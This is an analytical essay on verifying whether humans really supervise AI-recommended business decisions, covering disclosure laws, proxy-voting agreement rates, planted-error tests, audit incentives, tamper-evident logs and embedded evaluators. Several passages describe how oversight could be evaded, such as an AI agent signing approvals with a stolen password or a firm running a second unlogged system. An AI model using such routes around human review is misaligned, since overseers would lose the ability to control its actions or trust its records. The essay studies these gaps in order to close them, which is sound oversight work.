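*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check of employers' disclosures, in which 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5 per cent) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These figures don't prove widespread noncompliance. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether their own tools are covered, and an employer who decides that a tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything. Among employers required to publish an audit, the share that did so could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that published audits did. The investigators couldn't tell which employers had to publish, so *Null Compliance* concludes that finding no documents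 doesn't establish a breach.

The test makes a low count likely even among employers who rely heavily on software. Suppose two recruiters receive the same ranked list of applicants. One reads the applications and often departs from the ranking, while the other simply invites the top ten. The second recruiter's employer should publish an audit, and the first recruiter's employer probably doesn't have to. But the second employer could point to a policy telling recruiters to consider experience and references as well as the score, and may even believe the recruiters follow it. Deciding that a human is in charge also saves the employer the price of an audit and the embarrassment of a bad result.

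A later audit of the city's enforcement suggests that some of the silence reflected non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how the city handled complaints and inaccuracies in its reviews of employers. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, so some of the 17 may not be violations, but a few borderline cases cannot explain a gap that large. The gap also shows that a regulator's clean report is weak evidence of compliance if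 the regulator hardly looked.

### Layoffs and exempt AI systems

New York State went further by asking about causes. Since March 2025, the notice that large employers must file with the state before mass layoffs has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Press reports over roughly the first year found that no employer had ticked it, including large companies that were enthusiastic about AI elsewhere.

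If no employer ever ticks a box, a reader can't learn anything about a particular employer from an empty one. Employers have obvious reasons to leave it empty, since ticking it can attract press coverage and anger staff, and "restructuring" is usually also a true explanation.

Yet most employers who left the box empty may have answered honestly. Layoffs tend to have several causes, and an employer who cut 200 jobs after losing a contract may sincerely think that its new software had nothing to do with the cuts. Automation can also reduce employment without layoffs, when a company stops replacing people who leave and so has no notice to file. Some executives may exaggerate AI's role to investors and tell the truth on the form. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the notices with what happened to the work afterwards.

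The EU's AI Act lets the provider of a system judge how much it influences decisions. Article 6 exempts a system from the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption could cover software that only sorts documents or prepares material for a person to assess, but never a system that profiles individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market.

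Registration solves one problem with New York City's law, because a provider who claims the exemption has to make a statement that others can find and dispute. But the provider makes that statement before any customer has used the product. Suppose two employers buy the same tool for summarising job applications. A manager at the first also reads the applications, while a manager at the second reads only the summaries and follows their tone. The tool materially influences decisions at the second employer and perhaps not at the first, and the provider may have no way of knowing how either uses it.

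The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and abolishing the registration duty for exempt systems. Even on the original timetable, the database would be too new to show whether providers claim the exemption honestly.

### Why some answers are worth more than others

The trade reports are most informative when an algorithm acts alone. Such an algorithm is a distinct program with its own code, and its orders appear in the records of the firm and the exchange. A firm that attributed the algorithm's trades to a human would have to explain how the human placed orders at three in the morning or a thousand times a minute. An AI system that advises an executive leaves no such trail outside the firm, since its influence may consist of a paragraph that the executive found persuasive and that the other parties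 to the deal have no record of.

Incentives also differ. In New York City and under the AI Act, organizations judge for themselves whether humans are really in charge of a decision or product, and those that decide humans are in charge escape an audit or a set of costly duties. An investment firm has less to gain from either answer, because naming a trader exposes that trader to questions about market abuse, while naming an algorithm draws attention to the firm's code. That may be one reason the FCA complained that firms named managers, not that they hid algorithms, although hidden algorithms would also be harder for it to notice.

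It also helps to require an answer in every case. A European firm that played no part in choosing how to execute a trade must enter NORE, so a regulator can count those cases and question a suspicious one. In New York City, an employer that thinks its tool falls outside the law posts nothing, just like an employer that has never heard of the law. If both had to post a sentence explaining why they had no audit, they could still lie, but an inspector would have a claim to check.

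A legislature could borrow from the better-designed fields by requiring companies to name, in their annual reports, the person or software responsible for each purchase above $1 million. A company whose software could buy property without approval would have to name the software, and bank and system records could expose a false answer. Firms H and R would both name their chief executives. If nearly every company named a human, officials wouldn't know whether few companies let AI choose their purchases or many executives approved the AI's proposals without reading them. To find out, they would have to re-examine a sample of companies, as the Comptroller's auditors did with the city's 32, and check how the people named had handled the proposals.

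## Agreement rates and planted errors as evidence of supervision

Officials could learn little from the name of the person who approved any one large purchase, but hundreds of approvals by the same person might reveal a pattern. If a chief executive accepts every AI recommendation for years, including some that careful people would reject, an outsider has reason to suspect that nobody is reading them.

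### What mutual funds' votes reveal

American mutual funds have filed this kind of record since 2004. Every year they report to the SEC how they voted as shareholders on directors, executive pay, mergers and proposals from other shareholders. A large fund manager faces thousands of these ballots, so most managers buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, a firm that studies the ballots and advises investors how to vote. The two largest advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

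In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly (2026), who runs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, blames regulators for part of this arrangement. He argues that official statements about managers' duties led to a general belief that managers should vote on everything, and that outsourcing looked like the cheapest and safest way to do it. A law that required a human signature on every AI recommendation could have a similar effect.

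Iliev and Lowry (2013), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, compared funds' votes with ISS's recommendations over five years and found that about a quarter of the funds voted with ISS on nearly everything. That alone is weak evidence of automatic voting, because most ballots are uncontroversial. Management's own resolutions received average support of 95.6 per cent in 2025 (Stewart, 2026, *US Proxy-Voting Trends*).

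Contentious votes separate the funds much better. On these, the funds that Iliev and Lowry class as passive followed ISS in 86 per cent of votes on pay and 77 per cent of votes on governance, compared with 15 and 19 per cent respectively for active funds. Funds that voted against ISS or against the eventual result were also more likely to sell their shares in the next quarter, which suggests that they held a real opinion about the company.

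The overall agreement rate hides most of this difference. Suppose 95 of 100 ballots are routine and every fund agrees with ISS on those, while the other five are contentious votes on pay. At the rates above, a passive fund would agree with ISS on 99.3 per cent of all ballots and an active fund on 95.75 per cent. ACCF, an advocacy group critical of proxy advisers, counted 175 asset managers that followed ISS more than 95 per cent of the time, a threshold that even the active fund in this example would pass.

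Researchers have also looked for signs of attention outside the votes. Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry used the SEC's records of which investors had opened companies' filings on its website. Vote timing is another sign. ECGI's *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice* explains that a fund can let its proxy adviser submit the recommended votes automatically on a set date, so a vote on a different date means someone stepped in.

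*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses Glass Lewis's internal data on the timing and automatic submission of votes. Funds were more likely to vote manually when a meeting included a major proposal, such as a contested board election, or when a proxy adviser opposed management. Manual voting also rose sharply when a company had its first contentious meeting. So a fund that submits most of its votes automatically may be saving its attention for the ones that matter.

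The same data undermine the usual test of a fund's independence, which is whether it disagrees with its adviser. About 80 per cent of funds receive custom recommendations, which Glass Lewis produces by applying each fund's own voting policy. These differ from the standard recommendations on more than a fifth of ballots. When funds with custom policies submitted ballots automatically, they departed from the standard advice up to half the time on some environmental, social and governance proposals. Someone reading the filed votes would think that such a fund had exercised its own judgement, even if nobody there had looked at the proposal.

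Inattentive investors don't always agree with an adviser either. Iliev and Lowry (2026), in *Optional Shareholder Voting*, studied a wider group of investment managers that includes hedge funds and private wealth firms. Only 44 per cent voted on executive pay, and small managers tended to abstain or side with management. An investigator who looked only for agreement with ISS would miss these managers.

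An agreement rate of 100 per cent can result from an openly chosen policy, with no supervision of the individual votes. In September 2026, SEC staff cleared a Tesla programme in which individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting, and other companies can copy it (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). In December, the SEC said that managers of index funds may agree with their clients not to vote, or may use "mirror voting", which splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes. The arrangement needs full disclosure and the client's informed consent (Almazora 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

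Automatic voting can also attract people who want to steer it. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) compared how proxy advice and being informed each affected a fund's votes. Advice from Glass Lewis generally moved votes in the same direction as information did, but advice from ISS more often moved them the opposite way. They offer suggestive evidence that socially responsible investors had pressed ISS to slant its advice because so many clients followed it automatically. A supplier whose AI system advised thousands of firms like R would be a similar target.

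### What AI voting tools changed in 2026

JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for its American votes in 2026. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, would analyse data from 3,000 company meetings instead. Daly had encouraged this kind of change in his January speech. ESG Dive reported that he described an AI agent that could review hundreds of proxy statements and produce recommendations almost for free. But he said that models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

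In-house tools make the filed votes harder to interpret. Researchers could calculate agreement with ISS because many clients received the same standard recommendations. Proxy IQ's output is internal, so an outsider who sees JPMorgan's votes can't tell whether its staff rejected a tenth of the platform's suggestions or none. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would drop standard recommendations and give only custom advice, which removes another point of comparison.

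In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, Sadowsky (2026) argues that AI moves human judgement to an earlier stage, when people choose the training data, the weight of each factor and the rules for overriding the system. Those choices matter as much as a proxy adviser's voting policy but are less visible. The SEC could restore some of the lost information by requiring funds to file the system's recommendation next to each vote. Readers could then calculate the agreement rate, but they would still have to interpret it.

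### How often a careful supervisor agrees

Suppose that a company makes 100 decisions a year on an AI system's recommendation. The system is right 97 per cent of the time. The chief executive catches 60 per cent of its errors and never refuses a sound proposal. The chance of a refusal on any one decision is then 0.03 × 0.6, or 1.8 per cent, and the chance of a whole year without one is

0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%.

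About one careful supervisor in six would therefore finish the year with a perfect agreement rate. An inattentive approver who catches only 5 per cent of errors would have an 86 per cent chance of doing the same. In the earlier invented population of 200 AI-directed and 800 supervised firms, a perfect rate would raise the probability of AI direction from 20 to 57 per cent, but 130 of the roughly 300 firms with perfect rates would be supervised.

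More decisions make the evidence stronger. Over 500 decisions, a careful supervisor would have a clean record about once in 9,000 times, while the inattentive approver would still have one nearly half the time. A company might easily make 500 decisions about refunds, but not about warehouses.

A high agreement rate is weaker evidence of AI direction when the AI system is more accurate. If the system is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the supervisor has a 74 per cent chance of approving 100 decisions in a row, and a year without refusals raises the probability of AI direction only from 20 to 25 per cent. Anyone interpreting an agreement rate therefore also needs to know how often the system is wrong, and for decisions such as buying a warehouse, it may take years to find out.

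### How people respond to wrong advice

The 60 per cent in this example is an assumption, and experiments suggest that many people do much worse. Shaw and Nave (2026) report three such experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Those with access to an AI assistant could choose whether to consult it. They did not know that the researchers had set the assistant to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a confident explanation either way.

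The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People with no assistant got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be accurate, but 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence by nearly 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

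Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". A 30-second limit in the second experiment made people less accurate but didn't reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some participants earned a small payment and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they received, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. Because the researchers introduced the rewards and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped.

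A chief executive spending $4 million has more at stake than someone solving a puzzle for 20 cents, and probably knows more about the subject. The puzzles were also chosen because the wrong answer comes easily to mind, which makes them unusually hard to check. But a business proposal can also be plausible and wrong, and the executive may have hundreds to review.

The first experiment also shows why a few refusals don't prove supervision. Participants rejected 7.3 per cent of the assistant's correct answers and 20.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If someone with those rates reviewed 100 recommendations from a system that was right 97 per cent of the time, they would refuse about seven correct recommendations and, on average, fewer than one wrong one, so about nine-tenths of the refusals on record would be mistaken.

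### Approvals of AI agents

Data from people's everyday use of AI agents have a different weakness, because the agent's settings can determine the approval rate. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval throughout about 20 per cent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives more than 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions, and says that the rate of interruptions, which an approval log alone would miss, rises from 5 to about 9 per cent.

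In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where a second piece of software, a classifier, screens the agent's actions. Users who had been approving actions one by one could leave approval to the classifier. Their approval records would change even if they were as attentive as before, so a filing that compared agreement rates across firms or years would have to state which settings each firm used.

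### A natural experiment in child welfare

The most useful comparison is between how the same reviewer responds to good and bad recommendations. Outside a laboratory, researchers seldom know which recommendations were bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues found an exception in 2020, at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff there used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A software fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the researchers could later calculate the correct ones.

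The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This result is more hopeful than those of the puzzle experiments and easy to explain, since the staff had training and could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The fault acted as an accidental test and showed that the staff could tell good scores from bad, which their agreement rate alone would not have shown.

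### Planting errors on purpose

A company could run the same test deliberately, as airports have done for decades. Software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener should raise the alarm. The system records whether they do, then tells them the image was a test. This lets the airport check whether screeners are paying attention without waiting for a real bomb.

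A planted error might be a proposal to buy a warehouse at twice the price of similar buildings, or to take out a loan that breaks the company's own borrowing limit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, the overseer's ability, and whether the overseer can intervene effectively. So a competent person should be able to find the planted errors with the information available, and rejecting a proposal must actually stop it.

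Such a test measures readiness to refuse much more directly than an agreement rate does. Suppose a tester plants ten errors over a year and requires the supervisor to catch at least three. A supervisor who catches 60 per cent of errors would fail about 1.2 per cent of the time, and an inattentive approver who catches 5 per cent would pass by luck about as often. The table compares this test with the record of 100 ordinary decisions, again assuming a system that is right 97 per cent of the time and a reviewer who never refuses a sound proposal.

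| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of no refusals in 100 ordinary decisions | Chance of catching at least three of ten planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1% |
| 20% (the comparison group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment) | 55% | 32% |
| 42.3% (the group with rewards and feedback) | 28% | 87% |
| 60% | 16% | 99% |

Firm R's chief executive, who opens nothing, would catch no planted errors. In the invented population, if every supervisor caught 60 per cent of them and every inattentive approver caught 5 per cent, a failed test would raise the probability of AI direction from 20 to about 95 per cent. If only 2 per cent of firms were AI-directed, a failed test would raise the probability to 62 per cent, while fast approval times would raise it to 12.5 per cent.

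The test works less well on reviewers who catch only some errors. Someone who catches a fifth of errors passes about one time in three, so the result would depend heavily on luck. Planting more errors would reduce the role of luck, but a legislature would still have to choose how many errors a supervisor must catch.

The test also needs to measure how often the chief executive refuses ordinary proposals. A chief executive who decided every proposal by tossing a coin would pass about 95 per cent of the time without reviewing any of them. To provide evidence of how the chief executive treats bad recommendations, an annual report could give both results, for example that the chief executive refused seven of ten planted errors and nine of 390 ordinary proposals.

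### Objections to planted errors

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports this worry, since rewards and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. A one-day test that the chief executive knew about would show little about the rest of the year. The usual solution is to spread the planted errors across the year and make them look like ordinary proposals. A chief executive who knows that tests happen, but not when, has to read everything to be sure of passing. If that makes the chief executive more careful all year, the tests will have caused the supervision they were meant to measure, and a regulator would probably welcome that.

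That answer assumes that the person catches the errors. R's chief executive could ask a second AI system to check every proposal and then refuse whatever it flagged. The firm would pass, and might make good decisions, but software would have both made the proposals and determined which ones to refuse. Testers could make this harder by planting errors that depend on information the chief executive has and the firm's software lacks, such as a customer's private remark that it plans to leave. Such errors are difficult to invent and would run out quickly, so a pass is better evidence that something stops bad proposals than that a person does.

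Important decisions are also rare, and a board that makes 12 a year can't sensibly receive ten fake ones. If there were three planted errors and supervisors had to catch at least one to pass, about 6 per cent of careful supervisors would fail and 14 per cent of inattentive approvers would pass. Combining two years, with six planted errors and a pass mark of two, would reduce those figures to about 4 and 3 per cent. The company could also test smaller decisions, but the results might not carry over. Hu and colleagues found that funds pay more attention to contentious ballots than to routine ones, so a chief executive who misses errors in refund requests may still read a merger proposal closely. For the largest decisions, an investigator would probably learn more from notes, messages and questions about how the person worked.

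A planted error could do damage if someone approved it. Airports avoid this because the planted gun is only an image on the screen, and a company can avoid it by making its software block any such proposal after approval, before it reaches a bank or seller. The tester should also reveal the error promptly, because a chief executive who thinks the company has bought a warehouse might stop looking for one. Reading fake proposals would still take time, and an executive might wrongly dismiss an alarming but genuine proposal as a test.

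Finally, a test result can go out of date. A new chief executive may be less careful, and an update to the AI system can replace obvious mistakes with subtle ones. The company could repeat the test after each change, or plant one error a month and report the latest twelve results with the name of the reviewer and the version of the system. Repeated testing handles a change of reviewer fairly well but a better AI system less well, because testers can plant only errors they know how to construct. A reviewer who reliably notices a doubled price might miss a flaw in a long analysis that no tester could have written, and the filed score would not change.

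## What would make a firm file truthfully, and who could check

A company has an interest in anything it files about who makes its decisions, including its own planted-error score. Firm R might lose customers or pay more for loans if it admitted that nobody reads the AI system's proposals. Its statement that a person supervises them is therefore weak evidence unless lying is risky, which depends on whether anyone else could prove the statement false.

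### Known to insiders, provable to outsiders

Economists call a fact *observable* if the people dealing with each other know it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. The distinction is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Coal can contain so many kinds of impurities that the contract can't define "pure" in advance. If the mine supplies coal full of ash ten years later, both companies can see the problem, but the mine may be within its rights.

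At a company with several managers, one can often tell whether another is supervising the AI. A finance chief who attends the same meetings as the chief executive knows whether the chief executive reads the AI's proposals, but might struggle to prove it. Economists have designed schemes for such situations that require two insiders to report separately and penalize both if their reports differ. These schemes can fail if the insiders agree on a story, and they can't be used at Firm R, where only one human knows whether the AI is supervised.

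Contracts often replace a condition that can't be verified with one that can. For example, Hart describes venture capital deals that give investors more control if earnings fall below a set level. A disclosure law could likewise require firms to report approval times instead of whether a human supervised a decision, although firms could stage the approvals.

### Paying to find out

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a firm that raises money from an investor who can see the firm's uncertain income only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the income, because the firm would always report whatever income made the payment smallest. In the basic model, the best contract therefore sets a fixed payment, and the investor audits the firm only if it reports that it has done badly, then accepts less. This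 looks much like ordinary debt and bankruptcy.

Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. The firm still reports honestly because it might be audited, and the two parties pay for fewer audits. He notes that governments time bank audits somewhat randomly and reportedly choose some tax audits at random.

This is harder to apply to supervision for two reasons. First, a lender has to check only the few borrowers who say they can't pay, but nearly every company would say that a person supervises its decisions, so nearly every company would need checking. Second, Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error, which is a reasonable simplification for income but not for what a chief executive was thinking.

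### The condition for truthful filing

Suppose that Firm R gains *B* by passing as human-supervised. If it files falsely, there is a chance *p* that someone detects and proves this, and R then pays a penalty *F*. R keeps *B* either way, so lying is worth *B* − *pF* on average. If telling the truth is worth nothing, R has no reason to lie as long as

*p* ≥ *B*/*F*.

With *B* at $2 million and *F* at $10 million, the chance of detection must reach 20 per cent. A government can lower the required chance by rewarding firms that declare AI direction, as Delaware's draft would with its liability shield. If the reward is worth *D*, a firm that lies gives up *D*, so the condition becomes *p* ≥ (*B* − *D*)/*F*. A reward of $1 million would halve the required chance to 10 per cent.

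The chance of detecting a false filing is the share of firms that regulators audit multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes the false filing. If audits expose half of the false filings, regulators have to audit 40 per cent of firms to reach a 20 per cent chance of detection.

Raising the penalty looks cheaper, but it works only up to the amount a company can pay. With a $40 million penalty and no reward for declaring, a 5 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Townsend observes that audits could become extremely rare if there were no limit to how much a penalty could hurt. But if R has only $4 million, the real penalty is at most $4 million and the required chance rises to 50 per cent. If it has $1.5 million, no chance of detection is high enough, because even certain punishment costs less than the lie earns. The law would then have to threaten the signatory personally, with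 prison or a ban on running companies.

Harsh penalties also frighten honest firms if audits make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that regulators wrongly punish Firm H for saying that a person supervises its decisions. H will say so only if *B* − *qF* is at least *D*, so both firms file truthfully when

*q* ≤ (*B* − *D*)/*F* ≤ *p*.

With the $1 million reward and the $10 million penalty, regulators must catch R at least 10 per cent of the time and wrongly punish H no more than 10 per cent of the time. If the penalty rises to $40 million, both limits fall to 2.5 per cent. R becomes easier to deter, but unless the audits are very accurate, H might declare itself AI-directed to avoid being wrongly punished.

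### Signatories who are wrong but not lying

None of this deters a chief executive who sincerely but wrongly believes that they supervise the firm's AI. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, reviewed research and interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They found that as AI agents prove useful, people review the output less critically and gradually hand over authority that they never intended to give. Such an executive might sign a false statement without knowing it was false, so a bigger penalty for lying wouldn't change their answer, and a perjury charge would fail.

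Asking such people to think harder about the answer may not help much, because using AI can make people overconfident, as it did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

The law could penalise every false statement, even sincere ones. That would give executives a reason to check, but it would also punish careful people who misjudged a borderline case. I think it would be better to ask for facts that are hard to get wrong, such as how many proposals the chief executive opened, changed and refused. The law could also require the signatory to take reasonable steps to check that the filing is true, for example by arranging a planted-error test before signing. An executive who skipped the test would be negligent, while one who failed it would know the truth and so face the ordinary penalties for lying if they still filed a false statement.

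### Records that other people hold

Six sources of evidence could make detection more likely. The table lists what an investigator might learn from each about the warehouse purchase and the year around it.

| Source | Firm H | Firm R |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier's usage logs | Questions about nearby sales and requests for other buildings | Recommendations followed only by approvals |
| Electronic-signature and payment records | Signatures some time after each proposal arrived | Signatures within seconds, perhaps some during a flight |
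| Tamper-evident logs | Refusals and notes written at the time | Approvals with no notes, which R can't add later |
| Outside auditors | A story that fits the logs and the estate agent's memory | Good documents that may not fit other people's records |
| Whistleblowers | Colleagues who remember the chief executive refusing proposals | Probably nobody |
| Resident examiners | An executive who reads proposals and sometimes refuses them | An executive with little reviewing to observe |

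The supplier's logs are probably the most useful of these for a firm with no staff. Bollinger and colleagues likewise conclude that much of the most telling evidence is in closed records, such as data on how a model behaves in use. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to monitor but only moderately useful. Such documents might show a company's purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers, but H and R could both show that shift, since they take advice from the same system. When a company has authorised its AI system's actions, Bollinger and colleagues think detection requires internal data on what the people wanted and what the system recommended. Their methods are exploratory, and nobody has tested them against a confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control.

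A supplier's logs don't include H's telephone call to an estate agent or the register of sales that H's chief executive consulted elsewhere. R could also have a second AI agent ask sensible questions through its own chief executive's account. An investigator who relied on the logs alone might then mistake either firm for the other.

Banks and electronic-signature companies can help check filings because R can't edit their records. But those records identify an account or a device, and an AI agent with the password could produce the same signature as a human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes privacy-preserving tools for proving online that one is a real person. Requiring such a credential for every approval would make it harder for an AI agent to sign in place of an absent human, unless the human had handed the credential over.

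That would deal with impersonation but not with Firm R, whose chief executive is a real person who does click "approve". Firms H and R would present equally valid credentials. Similarly, even if the notary in the Maine foreclosure had truthfully certified that Jeffrey Stephan was in the room, that wouldn't have shown that Stephan had read the affidavit.

Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable. Each entry includes a short code that software calculates from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, every later code stops matching. If the firm deposits its latest code with an outsider every day, it can't recalculate the whole chain without being detected. The code reveals nothing to the outsider about the log's contents. Such a log would make it much harder to backdate documents, as employees of American mortgage companies did. However, it can't prove that an entry was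 true when it was written, and R's system could write "reviewed by the chief executive" at the moment of every approval.

Rewards for whistleblowers would make detection more likely at companies with staff, where any assistant or former colleague could report the chief executive. At R, the only potential whistleblowers might be an outside accountant or someone at the AI supplier, and neither would necessarily know whether the chief executive had read anything.

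### Auditors and resident examiners

How much an outside auditor adds depends on what the auditor can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. All three reviewers contributed on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. An auditor who relied only on Firm R's internal documents would be reading minutes that its AI system could have written.

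Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument applies well to supervision, because whether a chief executive would refuse a bad proposal depends on habits that someone inside the firm could observe.

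Anthropic has tried something close to this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what belongs in each category. The company compares the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

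METR's staff are there to assess the risks of AI, but one of their first reports dealt with a question related to who makes Anthropic's business decisions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. So even people with excellent access may not get a clear answer about what an AI system contributes.

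A resident examiner at Firm R would have an easier task if the chief executive carried on as usual, because a month without opening a single proposal is strong evidence that the chief executive isn't supervising. But the chief executive would know the examiner was there and would probably start reading the proposals. Supervision would improve while that lasted, though the examiner could learn about earlier months only from records.

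When the arrangement is voluntary, the company being examined also has a say in the access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Government funding would matter even more for a firm like R, which would otherwise choose and pay the person who might expose it.

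### What checking would cost

Resident examiners make sense for a few large companies but not for the nearly 2.3 million businesses registered in Delaware. Random audits are cheaper, but ordinary firms that use AI lawfully would bear most of the cost. Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms are AI-directed, all 1,000 say a person supervises them, and regulators audit 200 at random for $50,000 each. The audits would cost $10 million and, on average, cover 196 supervised firms and four AI-directed ones.

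Those figures may understate the value of the audits, whose main purpose is to discourage lying. If the threat of an audit persuaded all 20 firms to declare themselves, later audits would find no false filings. A legislature might then conclude that the money was wasted and cancel the audits, which would make lying profitable again.

Regulators could reduce the burden by concentrating on firms that make large purchases with few staff. This would miss some AI-directed firms, but it would spare businesses such as a bakery that uses AI to order flour.

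Checking also intrudes on people's privacy. An investigator needs travel records to find out whether the chief executive was on a flight when an approval went through, and the AI supplier's logs may contain employees' medical details or customers' complaints. H would have to hand over as much as R to prove that it had nothing to hide.

Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. A log of warehouse proposals would tell competitors where H planned to expand, and Anthropic gives commercial sensitivity as one reason it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. But a regulator checking a filing could examine the logs in confidence and announce only whether the firm's answer was accurate. The public would then have to trust the regulator, so occasional outside reviews of its work would be useful.

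Detailed records can also hurt the company that keeps them. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, asks whether the activity log that Delaware's draft requires could be used as evidence to remove an owner's protection from liability. Firms that can choose what to record might respond by keeping fewer records. If H's lawyers advised it not to keep notes, an honest review would leave as little evidence as no review.

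The hardest gap to close is probably the self-hosted model, which a company runs on its own computers, because there may be no supplier with usage logs to subpoena. Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders can see progressively less as companies move from cloud systems to partly local and then fully local ones. The hardware may leave an invoice, but that wouldn't show whether a person or an AI chose the warehouse.

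A law could require firms that host their own models to keep tamper-evident logs and deposit the codes. Honest firms would comply, including hospitals and law firms that self-host to protect confidential information. But a firm like R could run a second, unlogged system and copy that system's recommendations into the logged one. Strict rules for suppliers could therefore push the firms with the most to hide towards self-hosting, and the suppliers' remaining customers would then look better supervised than companies in general.

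### Liability without asking who decided

The opposing proposal is to hold the firm and the signatory liable for harm whether a person or an AI made the decision. California has partly done this by barring companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. The proposal also fits the theory of incomplete contracts. When a contract can't specify something, Hart asks who has the right to decide about it. The law could similarly settle who pays without investigating how the decision was made.

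The argument is strong for harm with an identifiable victim. If a firm has to pay for all of that harm, regulators don't need to know whether it supervises its AI system. Suppose that supervision would take $100,000 of the chief executive's time each year and reduce the expected harm to other people from $300,000 to $120,000. The firm will supervise, because spending $100,000 avoids $180,000 of harm and leaves it $80,000 better off. If a better AI system caused only $50,000 of expected harm without supervision, supervising it would cost more than the harm it could prevent, and the firm could reasonably skip it.

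Lawyers also have a practical reason to like this approach. The Innovation Attorney reports never having seen a dispute over someone's authority depend on the filed certificate in three decades of drafting Delaware agreements. Those disputes depended on internal documents. If courts look past the filing anyway, a new box on the form may add little for people who sue.

Liability has a limit similar to the one on penalties, since a firm with $1 million can cause $20 million of harm. Making the signatory pay as well helps only if the signatory has money, and a nominee who signs for a fee may have none. Personal liability for every bad outcome would also discourage careful people like H's chief executive from signing. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims, but before setting the premium, an insurer would want to know whether anyone reviewed the AI system's proposals. Insurers would therefore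 still need to establish who made the decisions, and they would pay for the audits.

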